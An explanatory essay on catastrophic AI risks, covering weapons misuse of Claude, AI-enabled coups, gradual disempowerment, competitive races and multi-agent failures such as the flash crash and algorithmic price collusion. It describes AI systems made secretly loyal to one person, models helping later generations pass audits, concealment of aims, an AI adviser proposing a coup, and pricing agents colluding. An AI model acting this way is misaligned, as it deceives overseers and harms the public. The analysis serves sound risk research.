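The group in Yemen used several instances of Claude in place of a team of software engineers. One wrote guidance code for missiles and rockets, one did research, and one reviewed the code. The group test-fired a guided rocket and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. In China, a researcher with apparent links to military institutes built software that ranks an enemy's air defences in the order to suppress them, and set its default scenario to twelve targets in Taiwan. A Russian team, who Anthropic believes were freelancers, designed a swarm of drones that could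 choose human targets and detonate without anyone's approval.

Anthropic banned the accounts in all six cases, and its filters had blocked many of the Yemeni group's requests. But the group had already built simulation tools that work without Claude. A state that trains its own models doesn't have to get past a company's filters.

A state might use AI weapons to start a war, or might lose control of one. In a scenario from Critch and Tsimerman, robots make each country self-sufficient, so governments have less to lose by falling out with their trading partners. War then breaks out between drone fleets with automated orders. Leaders who want to relax the orders look weak to their voters, and the machines can go on fighting while the people on both sides die.

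Such weapons would also let a government use drones to fire on a crowd of its own citizens without depending on soldiers, who can refuse, unless someone had designed the drones to block such orders.

### Why rulers need other people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the fact that even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to produce the country's wealth, any of whom can refuse. In 1973, the two most senior officials in the US Justice Department left office rather than obey President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. A third official dismissed the prosecutor, but public anger forced Nixon to accept a new one.

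Coups also depend on other people cooperating, or at least not resisting. Sixty troops removed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Groups that small can succeed only if the rest of the armed forces don't intervene. Soldiers in mature democracies rarely attempt coups, because they are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too.

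Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could remove this need for cooperation. They mean systems that surpass the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. AI was far less capable when they wrote in April 2025, but they thought such systems plausible within five or ten years. They describe three mechanisms.

**Singular loyalty.** An AI workforce could be openly loyal to one leader. Leaders have to earn human followers' loyalty and can lose it, but developers could train AI systems to obey, even if no one is planning a coup at the time. In one scenario, a country in a tense rivalry rushes to buy robot soldiers. The head of state is also the commander-in-chief, so having the robots obey him seems natural. Their developers train them to follow both the law and his orders, without specifying which comes first.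 If he later gives an illegal order, some of the robots may carry it out.

Careful designers would find this hard to avoid, because armies may not trust a robot to decide whether an order is legal, and in a constitutional crisis the authorities may disagree about what the law says.

**Secret loyalty.** An AI could also serve one person while appearing to serve an institution. Davidson and colleagues worry most about the heads of AI companies. Once AI systems do a company's research, its chief executive could tell them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him or her, and those models would build the same loyalty into the generation after that. Eventually an army might buy drones that one of these models had designed to share that loyalty.

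A secretly loyal AI system, as Davidson and colleagues describe it, would look for ways to advance its master's interests and adapt to obstacles. It would therefore have considerable agency, unlike a system with a hidden trigger that sets off one programmed response. It would resemble a scheming AI, except that somebody gave it the hidden aim on purpose. Researchers have already trained models to conceal their aims in experiments, but Davidson and colleagues describe this deception as basic and easy to discover. They thought that in 2025 it would have been very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model undetected.

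A few people might have exclusive access to the most capable AI. Rising costs could force most developers to drop out, or a government could merge several projects into one for security. The first company to automate its research might also pull far ahead of the rest. Davidson has estimated a 40 percent chance that the first four months of fully automated research would bring as much progress as three recent years. Many employees now have access to their company's best models because they need them for their work. If AI did that work, only the executives might still have access.

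The mechanisms can reinforce each other. In one fictional story, Dr. Reeves runs a US government AI project in 2030 and replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He comes to fear that the Pentagon will turn his technology into weapons. He asks his AI adviser what to do, and it suggests making every future system secretly loyal to him. When the president later tries to escalate a conflict abroad, Reeves has robots surround the White House. He seems to act more from fear of what others will do than from ambition. Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power, but they expect that most who seized it would have started with more modest aims.

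A coup could use AI without any robots. For example, if most officers relied on the same AI adviser, plotters could hack it to tell them all at once that the coup had wide support and had already succeeded, so that nobody resisted. An elected leader could also weaken the opposition slowly, using cheap AI labour to watch critics and find grounds for prosecuting them. If the government got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies, it would have less reason to care whether citizens prospered, as already happens in some countries with large oil revenues.

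### Would someone stop a coup?

Plots that involve many people tend to leak, because one whistleblower may be enough to expose them. Here the formula for the chance that at least one person acts works in the public's favour. Suppose building a secret loyalty into an AI system takes fifty engineers, each with an independent 5 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 92 percent. If AI does the engineering and only two people know, that chance falls to about 10 percent. AI can make one kind of catastrophe more likely by increasing the number of people able to attack, and another by reducing the number who could expose a plot.

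Courts, legislatures and military procedures would still exist, and armed forces have good reason to be cautious about machines that could turn on the government. Davidson and colleagues expect this caution but think a war, or fear of falling behind a rival, could overcome it. They also note that large antitrust cases often take years, while a company might need only months to pull ahead.

Davidson and colleagues' claim that plotters wouldn't need to control the whole army is less convincing. It relies on coups like those in Dahomey and Ghana, which worked because other forces didn't fight back. An army that still had many human soldiers might well fight back, especially in a country with a long democratic tradition. Davidson and colleagues suggest that plotters could hack other military machines to keep them from intervening, but this wouldn't stop soldiers who act without those machines.

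Auditors might discover a secret loyalty by testing how a model behaves in many situations, examining its internal activity or searching its training data. If they had a 30 percent chance of finding it in each generation of models, and the audits were independent, they would have an 83 percent chance of finding it at least once over five generations. But models with the loyalty could help later generations pass the tests, and the auditors might have weaker AI than the company they were auditing. The best time to catch the plot would be at the beginning, while people still oversee the research and other models might notice and object.

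Rivals with equally good AI could also resist a coup. Davidson and colleagues agree that the danger is greatest when one project is far ahead, and they acknowledge that this might not happen. The number of organisations training models near the frontier had been growing, and latecomers can often match the leaders' results cheaply a year or two later. Still, they think the number of leading projects is more likely to shrink.

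Competition between companies also doesn't help much against a president whose robots all obey him, whichever companies made them. It does help against secret loyalties if the army buys from several independent suppliers, because a plotter would then have to corrupt more than one. A successful plotter might soon lose power to his own AI if it had hidden aims.

Davidson and colleagues base their case that AI could enable a coup on history, trends in AI development and invented scenarios, so it is much more speculative than the evidence on hacking. But if such a coup succeeded, it might be very hard to undo. The new ruler wouldn't depend on human supporters, who have sometimes changed sides in the past, and strikes would achieve little if machines did the work.

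### The two dangers compared

| | Many weak attackers | One strong actor |
|---|---|---|
| Possible culprits | Thousands of people or more, any one of whom might be enough | A few heads of state, military leaders and AI executives |
| What AI replaces | Scarce expertise | Soldiers, officials and staff who might refuse |
| Access needed | A widely available model, perhaps through a stolen account, and often materials | Control of a leading AI developer, or of AI systems in the army or government |
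| Warning signs | Suspicious requests, unusual purchases, failed attacks | AI that must obey one person, blocked audits, secrecy about what models can do |
| Evidence so far | A laboratory trial and real hacking cases | Past coups and experiments with models that hide their aims |

Some cases don't fit neatly into one category. GTG-1002 was backed by a state, but it used a commercial product and got access by lying about who it was. A terrorist group with wealthy backers might do the same. Restricting the best models to a few trusted organisations would make such attacks harder, but it could also make a coup more likely.

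Small attackers are hard to spot in advance, because they can spread their requests over many conversations and use other people's accounts. But they are likely to fail in public before they succeed. If one attempt in twenty works, an average of nineteen will fail before the first success, and each failure gives the authorities a chance to learn. The authorities can't count on these early failures, because the first attempt still has a 5 percent chance of working.

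The signs of a coming coup might be visible for years, but each has an innocent explanation. Governments merge projects to keep secrets from their enemies. Companies restrict dangerous models to protect the public, and automate research because it is cheaper. Officials would have to decide when these steps had gone too far, and those with the most authority to intervene might be the ones who stood to gain from a coup.

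## How could competition lead to a disaster that no one intends?

People might lose control of their societies without anyone seizing it, if companies and governments kept handing work and decisions to AI because their competitors were doing so. Unlike a coup, this wouldn't require anyone to want power, or to fear what others would do with it. Each handover could make sense to those who chose it, even if together the handovers left people with no say over what the AI did.

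### The Production Web

Andrew Critch imagines such a disaster in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. His story starts with software that reads a company's accounts, messages and workflows and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can do almost all of their work, including some conflict resolution. Companies that automate too little fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry.

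Automated companies negotiate and deliver faster than human-run ones, and over time they trade more and more with each other. Together, those in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing can make almost anything, so they no longer need outside supplies. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages. Human-run banks are too slow for these companies, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the records they need to trace transactions.

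People benefit at first, because the companies sell them many goods at very low prices. This also makes it hard to build a legal case against the companies, since competition law deals mainly with harm to consumers. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies buy from and sell to each other, so they have no commercial reason to keep people alive. They slowly use up or spoil the farmland, water and oxygen until nobody can survive. In the version that Critch wrote with Russell, people can't agree on when or how much to slow the automation down.

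Critch's variants change which jobs go first and whether banks adapt. In one, governments also resist more, demanding regular reports on what the companies spend and how it helps society. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to follow or fall behind. By that point, shutting the companies down would mean a civil war against them and everyone who depends on them, so no government does it.

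The fastest variant takes little more than a year. A company releases free software for building automated businesses that negotiate by email and earn a digital currency. Within five months these businesses have deals with almost every major company. Some run anonymous news sites that leak true information about companies to make them more willing to deal. By the end of the first year the businesses are building 100,000 free houses a day and giving homeowners cars and yachts to keep them from pressing for regulation. Three of the businesses then start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories, and divide the planet among themselves to avoid a fight. The businesses plan, bribe and bargain, so this version involves a great deal of agency, but no business directs the others.

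Critch explains the shared ending by treating competition as a control loop, a mechanism that, like a thermostat, pushes a system back on course when it strays. If one firm keeps its human managers, it loses business to firms that don't, and machines end up doing more of the work anyway. Someone who has identified the loop can predict that machines will replace people, even without knowing which firms will make the change first.

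Developers could intervene by giving every AI system a strong preference against pushing people aside, or societies could reduce the competitive pressure. Critch considers both approaches valuable and arguably necessary, but says that more work is needed to define a tolerable level of pressure. His stories also don't establish how strong the pressure is, which matters because people would have far less time to react to a loop that removes inefficient firms within a year than to one that takes a century.

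### A race between careful teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small mathematical model to study how competition affects safety. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

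A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When skill mostly decides the race (a large µ), a team gains little by cutting corners.

Suppose there are two teams, µ and e are both 1, and neither team knows how capable it or its rival is. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time, for an expected payoff of 0.5. But if one team lowers its safety from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5 percent and its expected payoff to about 0.54. The other team has the same reason to lower its safety. They reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its choice alone, at a safety level of 0.5 each. The chance of disaster is then 50 percent, and each team's expected payoff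 has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25.

The general result for teams without information is

s = µ / (e × n),

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With five teams instead of two, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. A team's own carelessness matters only if it wins, which now happens one time in five instead of one in two. Cutting a corner still improves its chance of winning by about as much as before, so the temptation is greater. Less enmity has the opposite effect. At e = 0.5, two teams choose complete safety, and five choose a level of 0.4.

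Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. The table gives the chance of disaster when µ = 2 and e = 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it. When all capabilities are public, a team with a narrow lead cuts its precautions so that the runner-up can't overtake it. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters enough, adding teams makes the race safer, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took more risks. At µ = 10 and e = 1, the risk of disaster is 1.3 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five.

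In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real researchers were close to having no information, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies now publish test results when they release a model, so the bottom row may fit better, although their unreleased models remain private.

None of these percentages estimates a real risk. The model assumes that there is one winner, that only the winner's precautions matter, and that no government sets a minimum level of safety. Competition also doesn't always lower standards. Critch cites policy research that found precedents for races to the top and to the middle. But the model shows that teams can make a disaster likely even though they would all rather avoid it. The disaster might come from a single misaligned system whose makers took so few precautions because of the race.

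### Why societies have served people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Gradual Disempowerment* that competition could harm people by slowly reducing their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in each. They argue that all three have served people fairly well partly because none of them could function without people. Voting, strikes and boycotts give people some deliberate influence, but much of their influence comes from being needed.

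The economy is the clearest example. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of national output. Around 60 percent of output goes to workers as pay, a share that has changed little in over a century. People therefore do most of the work, and their wages pay for most of what the economy produces. If AI did the work more cheaply, people would have less to spend and less influence over what companies make. When earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving, workers moved to other tasks, but AI might eventually do those as well. People who expect this have less reason to spend years learning a skill, which makes them easier to replace.

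People in such an economy could stay rich, for instance by living on dividends or a state income, while losing influence over it. In a worse case, machines would outbid people for land and energy, and companies would stop making some of the things people need.

Ideas that badly harmed the communities holding them have tended to die out with those communities. But an idea no longer needs healthy human communities to survive if AI systems can write it down, recommend it and discuss it among themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give a mild early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody, sometimes hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it and journalists wrote about them, so Sydney entered the training data of later models. Some models from other companies fall into similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting.

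The need for soldiers, officials and taxpayers makes coups difficult, and it has also given rulers a reason to educate their subjects and sometimes to grant them rights. According to Kulveit and colleagues, this need contributed substantially to democratization in South Korea and Taiwan. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might become as unresponsive to its citizens as some oil states, though the comparison isn't exact. Norway has large oil revenues and a healthy democracy, but it was a democracy before it found oil.

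Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a healthy state to repair a damaged economy, or the reverse, can move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could buy food again, but they would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. If the government protected them from manipulative AI content by deciding what could be published, it would gain power over what voters know. More direct democracy would limit the state's power, but it would leave policy more exposed to preferences that voters had absorbed from the new culture. Companies could also spend their growing profits on lobbying for more automation, much as the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence laws and public attitudes.

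In this account, no AI system has to seek power, and each may do exactly what its owner asks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025), which describes risks by seven attributes, accordingly classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents.

### If every AI served its owner

Some researchers doubt that such a disaster could happen if each AI did what its owner wanted. In the comments on Critch's post, Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, asked where the harm arises. An AI that truly served a company's shareholders would compete hard and then use the proceeds for their benefit. If food or oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them for the shareholders as it had to secure electricity for the company's factories. If all the companies were heading for disaster, it would tell the board. Christiano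 argued that if a company keeps its owners' resources and lets the owners die, its AI is misaligned, regardless of competition.

Christiano also doubted that looking after people would cost a company much. Suppose most owners reinvest 99 percent of their income, while one reinvests 95 percent and spends the rest. He estimated that this owner's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew ten-thousandfold. (If wealth grows in proportion to the rate of reinvestment, the share falls by closer to a third.) People would need only a tiny part of an economy that large to live well.

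Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. He imagined an AI chief executive that regularly checks its decisions with the board at first. The checks slow the company down, so the board tells it to hold fewer. The AI may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every company's board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never manage to strike a deal. Critch added that it is dangerous to treat "almost aligned" as "aligned", since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero.

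Christiano was not persuaded, because he thought that an AI that behaves well only when someone can check, while understanding that its actions will kill its owners, is a central example of misalignment. Another commenter suggested that the two disagreed about how hard the checks would be. If a few people could do them in a couple of days, the AI would start out only slightly misaligned, and competition would explain why boards skipped them. If the checks took a large fraction of the effort of training the AI, the main problem would be the AI itself.

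Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the race model paper, agreed with Christiano. He pointed out that a few major powers produce a large share of the world's output, can overrule companies, and have so far avoided nuclear war with each other. If honest AI advisers warned their leaders that unregulated automation would kill them too, he expected the leaders to stop it. Critch put the chance of a race between cultures that ends in human extinction this century at 10 percent or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single power at no more than about 3 percent. By 2024, in a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, he gave a 50 percent chance that people will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. These figures are his personal judgements and are not derived from his stories or the race model.

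Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought the Production Web was plausible because it combined two failures, misaligned AI and poor coordination between people. If people largely fixed either one, he no longer found the story very plausible, and Critch agreed. Shah guessed that additional technical research would do more good on alignment than on coordination, but he thought a researcher's own interest in one or the other mattered more.

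Shah's view fits the example of the boards well. Skipping the checks is dangerous only if an unchecked AI drifts away from what its owners want, and boards would not accept that drift if they weren't afraid of falling behind. But his view assumes that what the owners want is clear. In the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one reader pointed out that people's wishes often conflict. Someone may want a long life but also want to avoid causing trouble or questioning a cherished belief. An AI could respect those immediate wishes, and so count as aligned, while its owner ended up miserable or dead. An AI that gave more weight to the owner's long-term interests might prevent this, but it would also be guiding the owner's choices.

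### Who would end up with the power?

Many critics of the gradual disempowerment argument accept that ordinary people could lose influence but expect other people to gain it. Another reader in the same discussion asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power if AI-run companies kept paying them, and what would stop a politician from winning votes by pointing out that people were starving while the country built gold statues for its AI gods. The reader asked for one simple story in which every step is plausible and power ends up with AI systems instead of shareholders or a dictator.

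One of the paper's authors was sympathetic to much of this, and said that gradual disempowerment matters partly because it makes an AI takeover more likely, as a race does. This claim is more modest than the paper's and easier to defend. A misaligned system could more easily seize a society that has handed its army and power stations to machines, even if nobody can explain how that society would otherwise gradually go extinct.

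In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who also worked on AI-enabled coups, takes a similar position to the critics. He finds the point about culture convincing, but thinks the most persuasive versions of the argument involve either misaligned AI or a few people gaining power over the rest. He also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, since people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and it could be a grave mistake to keep control from AI systems that are aligned and better at the job. He suggests too that people could deal with gradual problems as they appear, whereas the signs of a takeover or coup might come too late.

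This last point depends on whether people can still act when they notice a problem. If the state no longer needs workers or soldiers, a strike or a mutiny won't have much effect. Defenders also argue that income from property is less secure than wages. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives on investments can't if a government takes them. Defenders noted in 2025 that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics replied that these rules restrict AI systems at least as much, so the rules favour the people who are allowed to invest. If so, the result looks more like concentrated human power than rule by machines.

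Defenders of the argument have compared humanity's future to the position of the British king. Officials still collect taxes in his name, but he has little say in how much they collect or where the money goes. A critic objected that this history fits a violent takeover better, since Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave up power peacefully because they knew what had happened to the others. The comparison does support one part of the argument, that someone can keep a title and a comfortable life after losing nearly all power.

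Others defend the paper's stronger claim. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, an essay on the paper, considers gradual disempowerment the default outcome if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first, even if developers learn to align AI with its users. One commenter on the essay argued that current technical plans are necessary but not sufficient, because nobody knows what to do once they succeed. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, argued in an interview with Robert Wiblin that an AI perfectly aligned with you wouldn't protect you, because ordinary competition would still create a race to the bottom. Shulman would reply that well-advised governments can stop such a race, so the disagreement is mainly about whether governments would cooperate in time.

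Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out most of the ways societies push back. He finds that feedback in these scenarios only makes things worse, and that people slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. But people act on what they expect. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI could set off political movements and major conflict before such AI arrives. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity".

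His criticism is only partly fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice what was happening and stop it. They answer that companies would use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion, but they don't estimate how strong the resistance would be. The 2026 proposals to slow AI development suggest that some resistance has already begun. Jedlička also borrows an image from the historian Roland, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through. Competition makes it harder to refuse, since those who do may lose to those who don't. Conflict could also push in either direction, because a government that fears its rivals may automate its army faster.

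### What has been measured

Duvenaud describes research on gradual disempowerment as still at a "beta" stage, and most of the relevant measurements don't exist yet. Economists have long tracked labour's share of output. Its stability is evidence that earlier machines did not make people unnecessary, but it can't show whether AI will. Kulveit and colleagues propose new measures, including AI's share of national output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the proportion of popular culture that people create. They would also track the complexity of laws as a rough sign of whether citizens can still understand them. They don't yet know what level of any of these measures would mean that people had lost control.

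Rising wages would not show that people are keeping control as AI spreads. Kulveit and colleagues describe a simplified model, inspired by economists' simulations, in which wages rise with automation and then collapse before machines can do every job. A fall in labour's share of income would not show that people are losing control either, because they might own the machines and receive the profits. A more direct test would be to look for cases where a company or government department wanted to take a decision back from an AI system, and see whether it could do so without losing its customers or failing at its work.

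## What happens when automated systems of different owners interact?

Handing an economy over to AI would probably take years, but automated systems with different owners can do harm together within minutes, even when each does roughly what its owner wants.

### Three ways for a group to fail

Hammond and colleagues sort such failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

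Agents miscoordinate when they share a goal but choose incompatible actions. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. In 40 simulated encounters, the pair failed to clear a path 31 times. Copies without this training failed only twice.

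Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to reach an outcome that would have been better for some and worse for none. In a benchmark called GovSim, language models share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 percent of cases.

In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, for example when rival shops keep their prices high.

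More capable AI should reduce miscoordination, because agents with the same goal can tell each other what they plan to do. But it may make conflict and collusion worse, since a more capable agent is better at serving its owner at other people's expense.

Hammond and colleagues also list seven factors that can lead to these failures. The factors overlap, and the list isn't meant to be complete.

| Risk factor | How it does harm | Example |
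|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents know different things and have reasons to hide or distort them | A trading agent trained to make a profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark |
| Network effects | Small errors spread and grow as agents pass them on | After GPT-3.5 had rewritten news articles eight times, it got under 60 percent of factual questions about them right, down from 96 percent |
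| Selection pressures | Training or competition rewards harmful traits | In a game played over several generations, cooperation among GPT-4 agents began at about 70 percent and declined |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to each other's reactions | Two simple pricing programs on Amazon ended up asking $24 million for a biology textbook |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, or can't back out of threats | Automatic retaliation turns a false alarm into a war, as in the Flash War |
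| Emergent agency | A group gains abilities or goals that its members lack | Several models with safeguards together do something that the safeguards should prevent |
| Multi-agent security | Connections between agents give attackers new openings | One doctored image spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents |

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-known real case is the flash crash. Staff of two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, wrote the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). It centres on the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

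On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, prices were already swinging and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-mini futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* points out that the company could have sold the contracts in one block or had a person manage the sale.

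This rule works well if heavy trading means that there are plenty of buyers. But the first buyers included high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell quickly and avoid holding much for long. They soon resold the contracts, often to each other, which added to the trading volume. The fund's program would try to sell 1,800 contracts after a minute in which 20,000 changed hands, and 9,000 after a minute in which 100,000 did, even if most of those trades were resales of the same contracts.

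The worst of the crash came after 2:45, when the price of E-mini futures fell another 1.7 percent in about 15 seconds. In that time, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, nearly half of all trading, but kept only about 200, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Offers to buy had shrunk from $6 billion at the start of the day to $58 million. Meanwhile, other traders were buying cheap E-minis and selling the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

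At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. Many individual shares kept falling, partly because small investors had left standing orders to sell if prices dropped. More than 20,000 trades were at prices at least 60 percent above or below those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny a share and others at $100,000. By 3:08, most prices were close to where they had started.

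In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined records of every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before. They found that high-frequency traders followed the same pattern during the crash as on the earlier days. These traders and the slower market makers never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell. They could absorb ordinary sales but not one this large, so the price could collapse without any malfunction in their programs.

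### One culprit or many programs?

In April 2015, five years after the crash, police in London arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a British trader whom US prosecutors accused of "spoofing". A spoofer places large orders to sell, which make other traders expect prices to fall, then cancels the orders and buys at the lower price. Fortune (2016) reports that on the day of the crash, Sarao used a modified program to place about $200 million worth of sell orders, more than a fifth of all orders in the period, and changed them thousands of times before cancelling them.

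Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016. Prosecutors said he had contributed to the instability behind the crash. The original charges carried a maximum of 380 years in prison, but a judge in Chicago sentenced him to a year of home detention after he had helped the government identify other cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). He had already spent four months in a London jail.

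His share in the crash is still disputed. Fake sell orders on that scale could well have frightened off buyers when there were few left. But Fortune reports that his lawyers said experts had ruled him out as the cause, and that even the British judge who allowed his extradition wrote that he could not be blamed "wholly or mostly" for the crash. He may not even have been trading during the steepest fall. Slashdot's *Whatever Happened to the 'Flash Crash' Trader?* relays an account that he logged off a minute before that fall began. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, among others, also disputed the regulators' explanation, objecting to its emphasis on the fund's sale.

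Prosecutors accused Sarao of spoofing on about 400 trading days, and the flash crash happened on only one of them. So spoofing alone wasn't enough to crash the market, though it may have made the difference on a day when the market was already fragile. The fund's sale was the largest of its kind that year, but it too might not have caused a crash in a calmer week. If the crash required both, then Sarao and the fund each score 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility, since either could have prevented it. Nobody has established that it did require both. Sarao's guilty plea doesn't establish it either, because spoofing is a crime whether or not a crash follows.

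The five-second trading pause stopped the fall in E-minis without removing anyone from the market. This suggests that, whoever started the fall, it kept going because programs were reacting to each other faster than new buyers could arrive.

### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Price-fixing normally requires rivals to reach an agreement, which investigators can look for. Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020) found that pricing programs, given enough time, can learn to hold prices above the competitive level without one. Their programs used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps updating an estimate of how well each choice pays in each situation. When one program cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for several rounds, then gradually raised them again. Sceptics doubted that firms would use such programs, because they need long, costly training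 and competitors can easily exploit them.

Language models don't need that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) let two agents based on GPT-4 set prices for rival firms in the same kind of simulated market. The paper's demand formula implies these profits per round when the product costs 1 to make.

| Prices | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
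|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47, the competitive price | 22 | 22 |
| Both charge 1.93, the price a monopolist would choose | 34 | 34 |
| First firm charges 1.65, second charges 1.93 | 41 | 19 |

Competition usually brings prices down because each firm is tempted by the profit of 41 it would earn in the round when it undercuts its rivals. But if the cut starts a price war, the firm gains about 7 in the first round and loses about 12 in every later round at the competitive price, compared with keeping its price high.

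Each run lasted 300 rounds. The agents saw recent prices and their own sales and profits, and could leave notes for themselves, but they could communicate with each other only through their prices. Fish and colleagues instructed them to maximise long-run profit and did not suggest colluding. They tested two wordings of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. The first included an instruction to avoid anything that undermined profit, and the second included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. Prices ended up above the competitive level with both wordings, but they were considerably higher with the first, and the firms' combined profits came close to a monopolist's.

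To find out why, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices, so the references to price wars in its notes were at least part of the cause. In an August 2026 version of the paper, the main results also hold with the newer GPT-5.2 and when the two firms use different pricing agents.

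No owner asked for high prices, but the agents planned to avoid price cuts. They therefore showed more agency than the fund's selling program, which followed a single rule.

Other experiments have had similar results. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes one in which language models running competing firms divided up the market for several products without exchanging messages. It also cites work by Affonso (2026) in which online shopping platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping assistants, harming buyers without any agreement to do so.

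Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret. Many German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms from 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2020 study which found that adoption raised profit margins by 28 percent in markets with two stations and by 9 percent in markets with any competition. This fits the experiments, but margins don't show what strategies the programs used. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster than others, but firms whose markups were already rising may have been more likely to buy the software.

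### When every system makes the same mistake

Petrol stations and traders react to each other, but systems can also fail together without interacting, because they share a flaw. Suppose five AI systems check a piece of software, and each misses one error in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all five miss the same error only once in 100,000 cases (0.1⁵). If they are copies of one model that always respond alike, all five miss it once in ten cases, because the other four catch nothing that the first one misses.

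Even a small shared blind spot accounts for most of the errors that all five checkers miss. If one error in a hundred is of a kind that none of them can detect, all five will miss at least that share of errors, which is a thousand times the share that independent checkers would all miss.

Researchers call this dependence on the same system "algorithmic monoculture". *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces its formal study to Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), who showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than independent, less precise judgements would.

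One can estimate how many independent forecasters a group is worth. If N forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical), the group is worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the correlation was about 0.68 between agents using the same model, so ten of them were worth only about 1.4. At that correlation, even a million agents would be worth less than 1.5. A market of ten such agents answered 67.6 percent of questions correctly, no better than a single agent working alone (70.2 percent).

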